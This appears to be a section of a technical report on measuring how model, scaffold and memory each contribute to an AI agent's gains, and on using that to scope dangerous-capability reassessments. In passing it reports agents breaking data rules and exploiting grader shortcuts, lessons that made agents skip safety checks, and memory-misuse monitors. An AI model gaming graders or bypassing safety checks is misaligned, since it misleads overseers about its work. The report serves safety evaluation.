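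The evaluation noise σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points, and the variation between learning runs τ ranged from 0 to 12.3. For the memory method ReasoningBank, which of the two was larger depended on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, τ was zero for two models and 1.3 points for the third, while σ was about 4, so stores from separate learning runs were about equally good. On ALFWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, τ was 3.9 and σ was 2.4, so most of the variation came from differences between stores.

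A company that wants to know whether its agent's current notes help needs to consider only σ, because those notes are a single store that it can test repeatedly. A claim that a memory method helps also covers the stores that other learning runs would produce, so τ matters too. With the ALFWorld figures, testing one store 16 times estimates the method's average score with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, compared with 1.1 points for testing 16 separately learned stores once each.

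### The sample-size formula

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To detect a true difference Δ between two frozen configurations, each needs

n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

test runs. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are noisy. When the claim is about learning methods, σ² + τ² replaces σ², and n counts learning runs, each tested once.

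Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The median standard deviation between test runs was 1.5 points. At that value, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 test runs per arm (15.7 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, rounded up), and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The table gives their figures for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed.

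| Standard deviation (points) | Runs per arm for 1 point | For 2 points | For 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 51 | 13 | 3 |

The smallest entries are too low. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but an experimenter with one run per arm has no estimate of it, and two or three runs give a poor one. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. It did not reduce the spread in any of the six model-scaffold pairs, and it lowered the success rate of DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold, so the experimenter would be testing a different agent.

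The number of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. If pᵢ is the probability of solving task i, the evaluation noise on N tasks is

σ² = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N²

If the mix of tasks stays similar, cutting the test from 500 tasks to 100 multiplies σ² by five. The standard deviation rises from 1.5 to about 3.4 points, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 45 runs per arm instead of 9. Both designs use 4,500 attempts per arm.

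The invented coding team's assistant gained 8 points from its notes and 3 from the new scaffold. On 100 tasks with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the formula gives 3 test runs per arm to detect the 8-point effect. But the team has to estimate the standard deviation from those same runs, so the real power with 3 runs is only about 60%, and the team needs 4 runs per arm. Detecting the 3-point scaffold effect takes about 20.

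### Interactions need four times as many runs

Measuring an interaction takes four configurations instead of two, and the noise in all four adds to the variance of the estimate. With n runs per configuration, that variance is 4σ²/n, twice that of a simple difference, so each configuration needs twice as many runs to detect an effect of the same size. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 18 runs per configuration, or 72 in all, compared with 18 in all for a simple 2-point difference. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, and a 1-point interaction would need 71 runs per configuration.

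Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka moved three coding agents to a larger model, with about 50 usable runs in each cell. The agent called pi gained 0.0152 on their quality scale, with a standard error of about 0.002. It gained 0.0097 more than another agent, OpenCode, with a standard error of 0.0029. There were enough runs to detect this interaction between agent and model, but when the researchers scored the same programs on data from a later year, they could no longer separate pi's gain from the others'.

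Testing for an interaction, where the memory helps one model more than another, requires comparing the gains directly, not just checking whether each is significant. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, the memory software Recuris raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the airline tasks by 7.0 points (interval 1.5 to 13.0) and Claude Opus 5's by 1.0 point (interval −3.0 to +4.0). Only Sol's gain is significant, but the 6-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about 3.4 if the two results are independent, so it could be due to chance.

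### What this means for published comparisons

Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results from nine papers on methods for improving agents. The proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the margins ran from 1.2 to 6.6. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one learning run.

The table gives the number of learning runs per method needed to detect a true gap of each size, with one test per run. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which one run per method would identify the best of four methods.

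| Benchmark | 1.2-point gap | 3.4-point gap | 6.6-point gap | Best of four identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 67 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 51 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 73 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 | 33 |

A random guess would be right 25% of the time, so a single-run ranking on Terminal-Bench is mostly luck. Single-run rankings are probably slightly less accurate than the reported figures, because Zeng and colleagues drew the single runs from the same data that defined the correct ranking. The larger gains in their survey are not necessarily more trustworthy, since many came from grader shortcuts.

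Testing each learned result many times removes the evaluation noise, σ², but leaves the variation between learning runs, τ². At the 3.4-point gap, this would cut the required learning runs from 5 to about 1, 10 to about 5, 19 to about 9, and 23 to about 3. Terminal-Bench benefits most because nearly all of its variation is evaluation noise. Extra tests there also usually use fewer tokens than extra learning runs, which take about 43 million tokens each.

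Repeating a comparison a few times gives little protection against ranking agents wrongly by chance. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs, the weaker agent-model pair came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. They would have needed between 39 and 113 runs of each agent to tell apart two agents on the same model.

### An ablation with ten games per condition

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built an agent that plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which a run takes hundreds of decisions. For each decision, the software assembles a new prompt from separate layers, so the researchers can switch off one layer without changing the others. Two layers store learned state, one as summaries of past games and the other as a library of strategic advice that the software retrieves when a situation matches. The agent played ten games in each condition, at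 the lowest difficulty.

| Condition | Wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no memory or skills | 3/10 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no memory or skills | 4/10 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt, hand-written skills | 6/10 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt, skills filled in from templates | 6/10 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, hand-written skills and past games | 6/10 | 82.1 |

The headline comparison is 3 wins against 6. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.37, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the two conditions were equally good. The 95% intervals for the win rates are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. Cheng and colleagues say the result is directional and not significant.

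If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, a test with ten games per condition would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Since the baseline won 3 games, the skilled agent would have needed to win 9 for the difference to be significant. Reaching 80% power would take about 42 games per condition.

The weakest baseline in the 3-to-6 comparison also has a reduced prompt, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skills. The ablation that does isolate it had 4 wins against 6 (p ≈ 0.66). Detecting a difference between win rates of 40% and 60% would take about 97 games per condition. A typical game lasts 80 minutes, so playing both conditions one game at a time would take almost 11 days. That running time explains why so many agent ablations are this small.

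### Pairing on tasks

When both configurations attempt the same tasks, the experimenter can compare them task by task. If each configuration attempts each task once, the experimenter can use McNemar's test, which ignores tasks on which both had the same outcome and checks whether one configuration succeeded on more of the remaining tasks than 50/50 chance would explain.

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks without memory and 60 with it. If memory repaired 12 tasks and broke 2, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.013 if memory had no real effect. If it repaired 30 and broke 20, the probability would be about 0.20. A test that ignored the pairing would give p ≈ 0.16 in both cases, because the gap is 10 points in each. The Terminal-Bench experiment with Recuris had an almost even split, with seven tasks gained and five lost.

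McNemar's test doesn't directly handle several attempts per task, because four attempts at one task are not four independent pieces of evidence. A very easy task will succeed on all four. The Recuris developers therefore resampled whole tasks:

1. Draw 86 tasks at random from the 86 test tasks, allowing repeats, and keep every attempt at each drawn task in both conditions.
2. Calculate the difference in success rate on this sample.
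3. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

The resulting interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of test tasks as well as from luck on each attempt. Extra attempts reduce only the second. If memory helps with refunds and hurts with exchanges, a thousand attempts at the same 86 tasks will measure its effect on those tasks precisely but leave its effect on customers' requests in general uncertain.

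A finer measure can also reduce noise. Zeng and colleagues found that checks on an agent's behaviour, such as whether its test commands show their errors in full, were 13 to 57 times less noisy than whether it solved the task. These checks can show that a change affected the agent's behaviour, but an agent that passes more of them doesn't necessarily solve more tasks.

Extreme runs also inflate the noise. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding all ten cut the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107, which lowers the number of runs needed by about a third. The exclusion was legitimate because the researchers checked every run's code against the rules, whatever its score. Dropping only the runs that look odd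 would bias the result.

### Rerunning an unchanged system

The simplest way to find out how small a difference a test can detect is to run the same configuration twice and analyse the two sets of results as if they came from an ablation. The Recuris developers did this with their empty starting package. The difference was 0.00 points, with an interval from −6.98 to +7.27.

The width of that interval matters more than the zero, which is partly luck. The width implies a standard error of about 3.6 points. A test has 80% power when the true difference is 2.8 standard errors, so with 86 tasks and four attempts each, this one reliably detects only effects of about 10 points or more. The gains the developers reported on those tasks were mostly 9 to 17 points, which is large enough, but the test would usually miss a component that adds 4 points.

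An unchanged rerun also gives a baseline for counting regressions. Accepted patches broke 4 of the 42 tasks (9.5%) that the agent had previously solved on every attempt, while a rerun of an identical package broke 25.9%. But the software accepted patches partly because they caused few regressions, so the lower figure may reflect selection rather than safer patches.

### A gate that threw out good patches

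That acceptance step, called a gate, is a small ablation. For each proposed patch to the agent's memory, the software ran the old and new packages on 10 to 14 development tasks and rejected the patch if it appeared to break too much. When the developers ran an unchanged package twice on a set that small, the interval for the difference was −12.1 to +11.1 points.

The gate rejected 18 patches. The intervals for all 18 differences included zero, and 17 of the differences fell within the range that an unchanged package would produce. Three of the rejected candidates later beat the starting package on the 86 held-out tasks, with intervals that excluded zero. In one series of learning rounds, the gate admitted no patches, yet the second-round package scored 11.92 points above the starting package (interval 4.65 to 19.19).

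In another series, the developers recorded the gate's decisions without enforcing them. The gate would have rejected two of the three patches for apparent losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points. On the held-out tasks, all three packages scored 14.5 to 18.0 points above the starting package. The gate compared each patch with the package before it, so the rejected patches may have added little, but losses that large did not appear on the held-out tasks.

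The developers describe the gate as cautious. That is a drawback if it rejects a 12-point gain, but more lenient gates can accept changes that don't help. Zeng and colleagues followed two methods that accept a change when it scores higher on a few test tasks. The agents' scores appeared to rise by 6.9 to 9.0 points during learning, but when the researchers retested every version eight times, the changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Each round had kept whichever version was luckiest, so the score used to accept a change can't also be used to estimate its value.

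### Stopping early without fooling oneself

If an experimenter tries to avoid doing all 36 runs by checking the results after every few runs and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05, each check is another chance for a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks, an ablation of a useless component has about a 14% chance of looking significant at some point, instead of 5%.

Sequential tests let the experimenter check the results after every task. One simple version works like a bet. The experimenter starts with a stake of 1 and looks only at tasks where the agents with and without memory had different outcomes. The stake is multiplied by 1.4 when the agent with memory succeeded and by 0.6 when it failed. If memory makes no difference, both outcomes are equally likely, so the stake stays the same on average and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can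 therefore conclude that memory helps if the stake reaches 20.

A memory that won every time would bring the stake to 20 after nine such tasks, and one that won 70% of the time would need about 40 tasks. If the effect is tiny, the stake may never reach 20, and the experimenter has to stop without a conclusion.

*PACE* (2026) proposes a test with this kind of guarantee for agents that modify themselves. Zeng and colleagues cite it as a direct study of how repeated noisy comparisons lead to false acceptances. A gate that uses this kind of test could keep evaluating a doubtful patch instead of rejecting it after a dozen tasks.

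### Showing that a component adds nothing

A non-significant ablation means that the experiment could not distinguish the component's effect from zero, not that the effect is zero. For example, in *AgenticSTS*, adding summaries of past games left the number of wins at 6 out of 10, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that this memory is "saturated" at the lowest difficulty. But the interval for its effect on the average score runs from −21.7 to +14.9 points. The upper end is nearly as large as the 15.9-point gain from the hand-written skills, which the paper treats as its main finding.

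To show that a component adds nothing that matters, the experimenter needs an equivalence test:

1. Before the experiment, choose a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter in practice.
2. Test whether the data rule out a gain of δ or more, and separately whether they rule out a loss of δ or more, each at the 5% level.
3. Conclude that the component makes no practical difference only if both tests succeed.

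This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −δ and +δ. When an experiment is small and noisy, an ordinary test tends to find "no effect", but an equivalence test is inconclusive because the interval is too wide to fit inside the margin.

The Recuris developers claim that their software, with an empty store, adds nothing measurable to any of four models. To pass a test of this claim, a model's 90% interval, scaled down from the published 95% one, must lie within 5 points of zero. Only Qwen3.5-9B clearly passes, with an interval from about −4.5 to +4. Qwen3.6-35B is borderline. GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash fail because their intervals include gains of up to about 11 and 6 points, respectively.

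The developers also call the two versions of their skill-writing Meta-Agent "statistically interchangeable". The interval for the difference between their packages runs from −7.85 to +4.65, so one version could be almost 8 points worse than the other, when each gained only about 10 points over the starting package. The developers point out that the difference is smaller than the noise of an unchanged rerun, but a noisier test would have made that even easier to show.

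Showing that a component has no meaningful effect can take only slightly more runs than detecting an effect. If the component has no effect and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, showing that its effect is within a margin of 2 points takes about 10 test runs per arm, compared with 9 to detect a 2-point gain. A developer who only wants to know whether the component is safe to delete needs about 7, because they only have to rule out a benefit of 2 points or more. The number of runs needed grows quickly as the true effect approaches the margin, and it also grows with noise. Cheng and colleagues, for example, would need about 300 games per condition to show that the summaries of past games change the average score by less than 5 points either way.

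Another way to check an experiment that finds no difference is to test whether it can detect a change that ought to matter. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not reliably rank their three agents, so they tested a larger model with the same setup. The three agents together improved by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors from zero. The setup could detect this gain, so any gap between the agents was probably smaller.

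## How can attribution decide which component to reassess?

A developer that changes an agent has to decide how much of the agent's last safety assessment to repeat. If a dangerous capability grew because one agent wrote useful notes to its memory, retesting that agent may be enough. If it grew because of a new base model, the old results may no longer hold for any product that runs the model.

### What developers have committed to retest

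The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1, OpenAI still used the framework to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

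OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July 8. The company commits to publishing a Risk Report on its deployed models every three to six months and to analysing some models between reports.

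| What changed | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Test every frontier model before external release | Test models in scope before deployment | Extra analysis if a model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Covers new fine-tuning access for users, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Reassess if further training materially changes capabilities | No specific rule |
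| Tools and scaffold | Covers agents that substantially extend the frontier, and new features that make earlier reports inapplicable | Reassess if integrations materially increase risk | No specific rule |
| Learned state | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The rules in the governance framework's column for fine-tuning and integrations apply to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI gives fine-tuning and integrations as examples of changes that could undermine its reasons for accepting a model's risks.

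No rule specifically covers an agent's learned state, mainly because the existing rules depend on something the developer does, such as training a model or adding a feature. An agent can save 500 notes without anyone releasing anything. The phrase "new or updated deployment" might still cover that agent, and OpenAI also allows for lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A capability gap between an experienced agent and a fresh instance would be such a reason only if someone measured it.

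Under the governance framework, OpenAI also checks every six months whether the report on each of its most capable models needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. An agent tested with the same weights and an empty memory store would probably score about the same as six months earlier, even if agents in use throughout that period had become much more capable.

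Agents' experience can also change a model's weights, if the developer trains the model on records of their work. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it has fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capabilities have risen significantly. Comparing the model before and after such training, with the same scaffold and an empty memory store, would show whether that exception applies.

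Anthropic's policy leaves a similar gap for scaffolds. An improvement to Claude Code would normally wait for the next Risk Report, unless the company judged that it had deployed a significantly more capable model. Under the broader 2024 version, Anthropic planned a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements". Davidson and colleagues used that term for both further training and the software around a model. If Anthropic meant the same, six months of scaffold improvements would have required new tests.

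One of the policy's current thresholds depends on more than the weights. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. New tools or permissions could therefore bring an unchanged model closer to the threshold, but the policy has no rule calling for a retest after such a change.

The Preparedness Framework partly accounts for later scaffold gains. OpenAI tests with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and it still treats the result as a lower bound. But the test conditions don't include earlier work in which the agent could have built up notes.

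### From the source of a gain to the scope of a retest

An ablation can fill some of these gaps because it shows which deployments share the component that produced a gain.

| Source of the gain | Deployments that share it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Every product that runs the model | The model in the strongest available scaffold, then the highest-risk products |
| Scaffold | Every agent on that release | The new scaffold with each model it can run, including older ones |
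| Shared skill library | Every agent that loads it | The library with each model that uses it |
| One memory store | The agent that owns it | That agent, then a sample of other agents' stores |
| Interaction | Deployments that have all the interacting parts | The combination |

A new scaffold can make a model more capable long after the developer assessed it. Two context-management settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights. If a new scaffold raises a dangerous capability by that much, the old assessments of every model that can run in it become doubtful.

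Testing a shared skill library with only the strongest model isn't enough. GPT-4o gained 3 points on ALFWorld from the library it wrote, while the small Qwen3.5-9B gained 44 from the same library. A developer that tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that the library hardly mattered. On a dangerous task, a gain as large as Qwen's could move a model from well below a threshold to near it.

A gain in a single memory store affects only the agent that owns it, but the process that filled that store may be running in thousands of other agents. The developer can test a random sample of those agents' stores. If all 59 stores in a sample stay within the limit, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the stores exceed it. If 5% did exceed it, the chance of drawing 59 acceptable stores in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This assumes that each test classifies its store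 correctly.

Interactions between components can narrow or widen the scope of reassessment. If a gain appears only when an agent has both the new model and the notes, agents with just one of them are unaffected, and removing either undoes the gain. If either one produces most of the gain alone, the developer has to retest every agent that has the new model or the notes, and remove both to undo the gain.

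A component's share of the credit is a poor guide to what needs reassessing. In the invented company's example, the Shapley values were 17.5 points for the new model and 12.5 for memory. With a safety margin of 20 points, each share would look acceptable, but the agent with both components gained 30 points. Developers should compare the margin with the scores of configurations that people actually use.

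### An example with a 10-point margin

Suppose an agent scored 40% on a test of hacking skills in its last full assessment, and its developer would require stronger safeguards at 50%, leaving a safety margin of 10 points. Three months later, the model, scaffold and notes have all changed. The developer tests the agent with its notes and tests a fresh instance without them. It also reruns the old version so that all three scores come from the same occasion.

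| Agent | Change from the old version (points) | 95% interval | Upper limit within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance | +2 | −3 to +7 | Yes |
| Experienced agent | +12 | +6 to +18 | No |

The fresh instance is unlikely to be more than 7 points better than the old agent, so the earlier assessment still covers agents that new customers install. The experienced agent could be 18 points better, so it needs a full reassessment. It may not have crossed the 50% line, though, because its true gain could be as small as 6 points.

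The notes account for about 10 of the 12 points. If the two intervals were independent, the notes' contribution would lie between about 2 and 18 points. The actual interval is narrower because both changes are measured from the same earlier score, so subtracting one change from the other cancels that score's noise.

To find out whether the notes need the new model and scaffold, the developer can give the current notes to the old version of the agent. If that version gains 11 points, the notes work without the update, and customers who haven't upgraded are also affected. If it gains 1 point, the interaction is 12 − 2 − 1 = 9 points, and the retest can focus on upgraded agents that have accumulated notes. Interaction estimates are noisy, so the developer should retest both groups if it cannot rule out either possibility.

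### Why the upper limit matters more than the estimate

The developer compares the upper end of the interval with the margin because skipping a necessary reassessment can leave a dangerous agent in use, whereas an unnecessary one wastes time and money. Suppose the margin and the true gain are both 10 points. The estimate would fall below the margin in half of all experiments, and a developer that relied on it would then skip the reassessment. The upper end of a 95% interval would fall below the margin in only 2.5% of experiments.

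Reassessing only after a statistically significant change would be even less safe. A gain of 8 points with an interval from −2 to +18 is not significant, but the true gain could be well above the margin. A developer could then avoid reassessments by running small, noisy tests.

Using the upper limit reverses that incentive. Suppose an agent has not changed, and its score on a 100-task test varies by 3.4 points between runs, as in the earlier sample-size example. With one test run of each version, the interval extends 9.4 points on either side of the estimate, and its upper end exceeds the 10-point margin in about 45% of experiments. With four runs of each, it does so in about 1%. Developers who run more tests therefore face fewer unnecessary reassessments. The method resembles an equivalence test, except that it rules out only an increase.

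OpenAI applies a similar principle to capability thresholds. It has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic also accepts a low standard of proof when attributing faster AI progress to automation. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed and it is "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the increase.

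The interval accounts only for chance variation in test results, not for the possibility that somebody builds a better scaffold than the developer's. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the scaffold moved GPT-6 Astra's score by at least 36 points. A 10-point margin would offer little protection against a change that large, so the developer has to use the strongest scaffold it can find.

The size of the margin is also hard to justify. Anthropic dropped a fixed 6× buffer from its testing method in 2024, explaining that evaluation science was not yet mature enough to predict precisely how much buffer a model needed. The 10-point margin in this example is invented, and a developer would have to justify its own figure.

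### Ordinary tasks and dangerous ones

Most published ablations use ordinary work such as repairing software or handling refunds, and a component that contributes little to that work might contribute much more to a cyberattack. Even among harmless tasks, a component can help on one and hurt on another. Memory's small Shapley value, for example, changed sign between mathematics problems and HotpotQA.

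The developer can avoid most of this problem by comparing the experienced agent and the fresh instance on the dangerous-capability test itself. The developer can then use results from ordinary tasks to help decide which components to test first, but those results can't justify leaving one out.

On dangerous tasks, an agent with notes may score higher than a fresh instance only because it refuses fewer harmful requests. This is a realistic concern, since harmless lessons made agents skip safety checks in experiments by Liang and colleagues. Testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does in its capability tests, removes most of the difference in refusals. The developer should still measure refusals separately, because an agent that refuses less is more dangerous even if it is no more capable.

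The measured gain from memory also depends on which notes the agent has saved. An agent that has spent three months on office work has probably saved little that would help with an attack, but an attacker could make it practise on related tasks for weeks and keep the lessons. OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Applied to learned state, that aim suggests testing the agent with an empty memory store, a typical one and one built by deliberate practice. The practised store might raise the score a great deal even if the typical one added nothing.

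### How long an attribution stays valid

An attribution describes one model, one scaffold and one snapshot of the agent's notes, and any of them can change soon after the test. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code between March 4 and April 16, 2026, a period shorter than the three-month minimum between its Risk Reports. The notes can change the result even without a release. In experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, unsafe replies became more common as memory stores grew.

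The developer can limit this problem by recording the exact versions it tested and setting an expiry condition for each component. A result for the scaffold could expire with the next scaffold release, and a result for a memory store could expire after a set number of interactions. Calendar time suits memory stores less well because a busy agent may write more notes in a week than another writes in a year. The developer doesn't need to repeat the whole attribution each time. Running a 100-task test four times on each of the fresh instance, the experienced agent and the old version takes 1,200 attempts.

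Monitoring can catch some problems between tests. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares each request with the memories the agent has retrieved for it and predicts, before the agent answers, whether the reply will misuse those memories. The prediction is based on how similar the request and memories are, whether they concern the same people and details, and how old the memories are. The monitor caught about 97–98% of violations on requests it had not seen before, but that figure doesn't show how many safe requests it also flagged. Because the monitor detects misuse of stored information, it would not detect that an agent's notes had made the agent better at hacking.

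### The case for testing the complete system

A developer could skip attribution and test the complete agent as customers use it. This directly shows whether the agent stays within the safety limit. It also needs fewer runs, because it compares only the two complete agents, not all eight combinations of old and new model, scaffold and learned state.

The difference is larger for the most thorough assessments. OpenAI uses what it calls deep dives to confirm the results of its automated tests. These can include attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous behaviour and laboratory studies by outside organisations. Repeating a laboratory study eight times to measure each component's contribution would rarely be practical.

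Testing components separately can also mislead a developer about the whole agent. Jarmak finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system, so a developer that retests only the model may miss the cause. When two components can substitute for each other, removing either one alone lowers performance only slightly. A developer that judged each by its removal would therefore find no reason to reassess, but testing the complete agent against the old one would reveal the whole gain.

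OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes the system-level approach. At each stage of development and deployment, the company checks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It does not rely on any single safeguard, so that the others can limit the harm if one fails.

These are good reasons to test the complete system first and to attribute a gain only if the result exceeds the margin. But an agent product can consist of thousands of different systems, because each customer's agent has its own memory store. With 1,000 agents, four runs of the 100-task test on each would take 400,000 attempts. Testing a fresh instance and 59 randomly chosen stores takes 24,000. The smaller test is enough only if the agents are identical apart from their stores. If some also have extra tools or run on another model, each of those groups needs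 its own sample.

Anthropic already allows itself to analyse similar models together in a Risk Report if it justifies the grouping. Ablation results could justify grouping agents in the same way. For example, a developer could group agents with different notes if it had shown that the notes raised scores on the dangerous-capability test by less than the margin.

### Using the result to choose a remedy

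When a complete agent exceeds its margin, the developer has to decide what to change. In the example with the 10-point margin, emptying the experienced agent's memory store should reduce its gain from 12 points to about 2 while keeping the new model and scaffold. Reverting to the old model could take the upgrade away from every customer and leave the notes in place. The developer should test the agent again after any change, since other parts of the scaffold may depend on whatever was removed.

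If the gain comes from an interaction between components, the developer can remove whichever is less useful. For instance, it could keep both the new model and the memory feature but switch memory off for agents with access to sensitive systems. If a few notes in memory cause the gain, testing notes individually can identify them, and the customer can keep the rest.

In April 2026, Anthropic used an ablation to decide which part of Claude Code to repair. After the ablation traced a lower evaluation score to one system prompt instruction, the company withdrew that instruction and kept both Opus models in service. This was an ordinary quality problem, however, and Anthropic wasn't using the ablation to limit a reassessment of dangerous capabilities.

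OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 involved dangerous capabilities but set its scope differently. The Free Press Journal reported that the company kept many research workloads related to Astra or to cybersecurity on hold until they met a tougher security standard, so the scope was defined by model and subject. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor Anthropic's policy describes a case in which component results narrowed or directed a reassessment, and neither includes the scope rules set out above.

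The source of a gain also affects which safeguards can work. OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". If an ablation showed that most of such a capability disappeared without certain tools, the developer could withhold those tools in its own products. But customers who use the model through an API could still build their own scaffold and supply the tools.

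Security measures also depend on which component a capability gain comes from. Someone who steals a model's weights gets whatever ability is in them and can add any scaffold, but does not get the developer's skill library. If the library raises a dangerous capability, the developer has to protect it as well as the weights. The library may be a few text files that every agent loads, which would make it much easier to copy than the weights.
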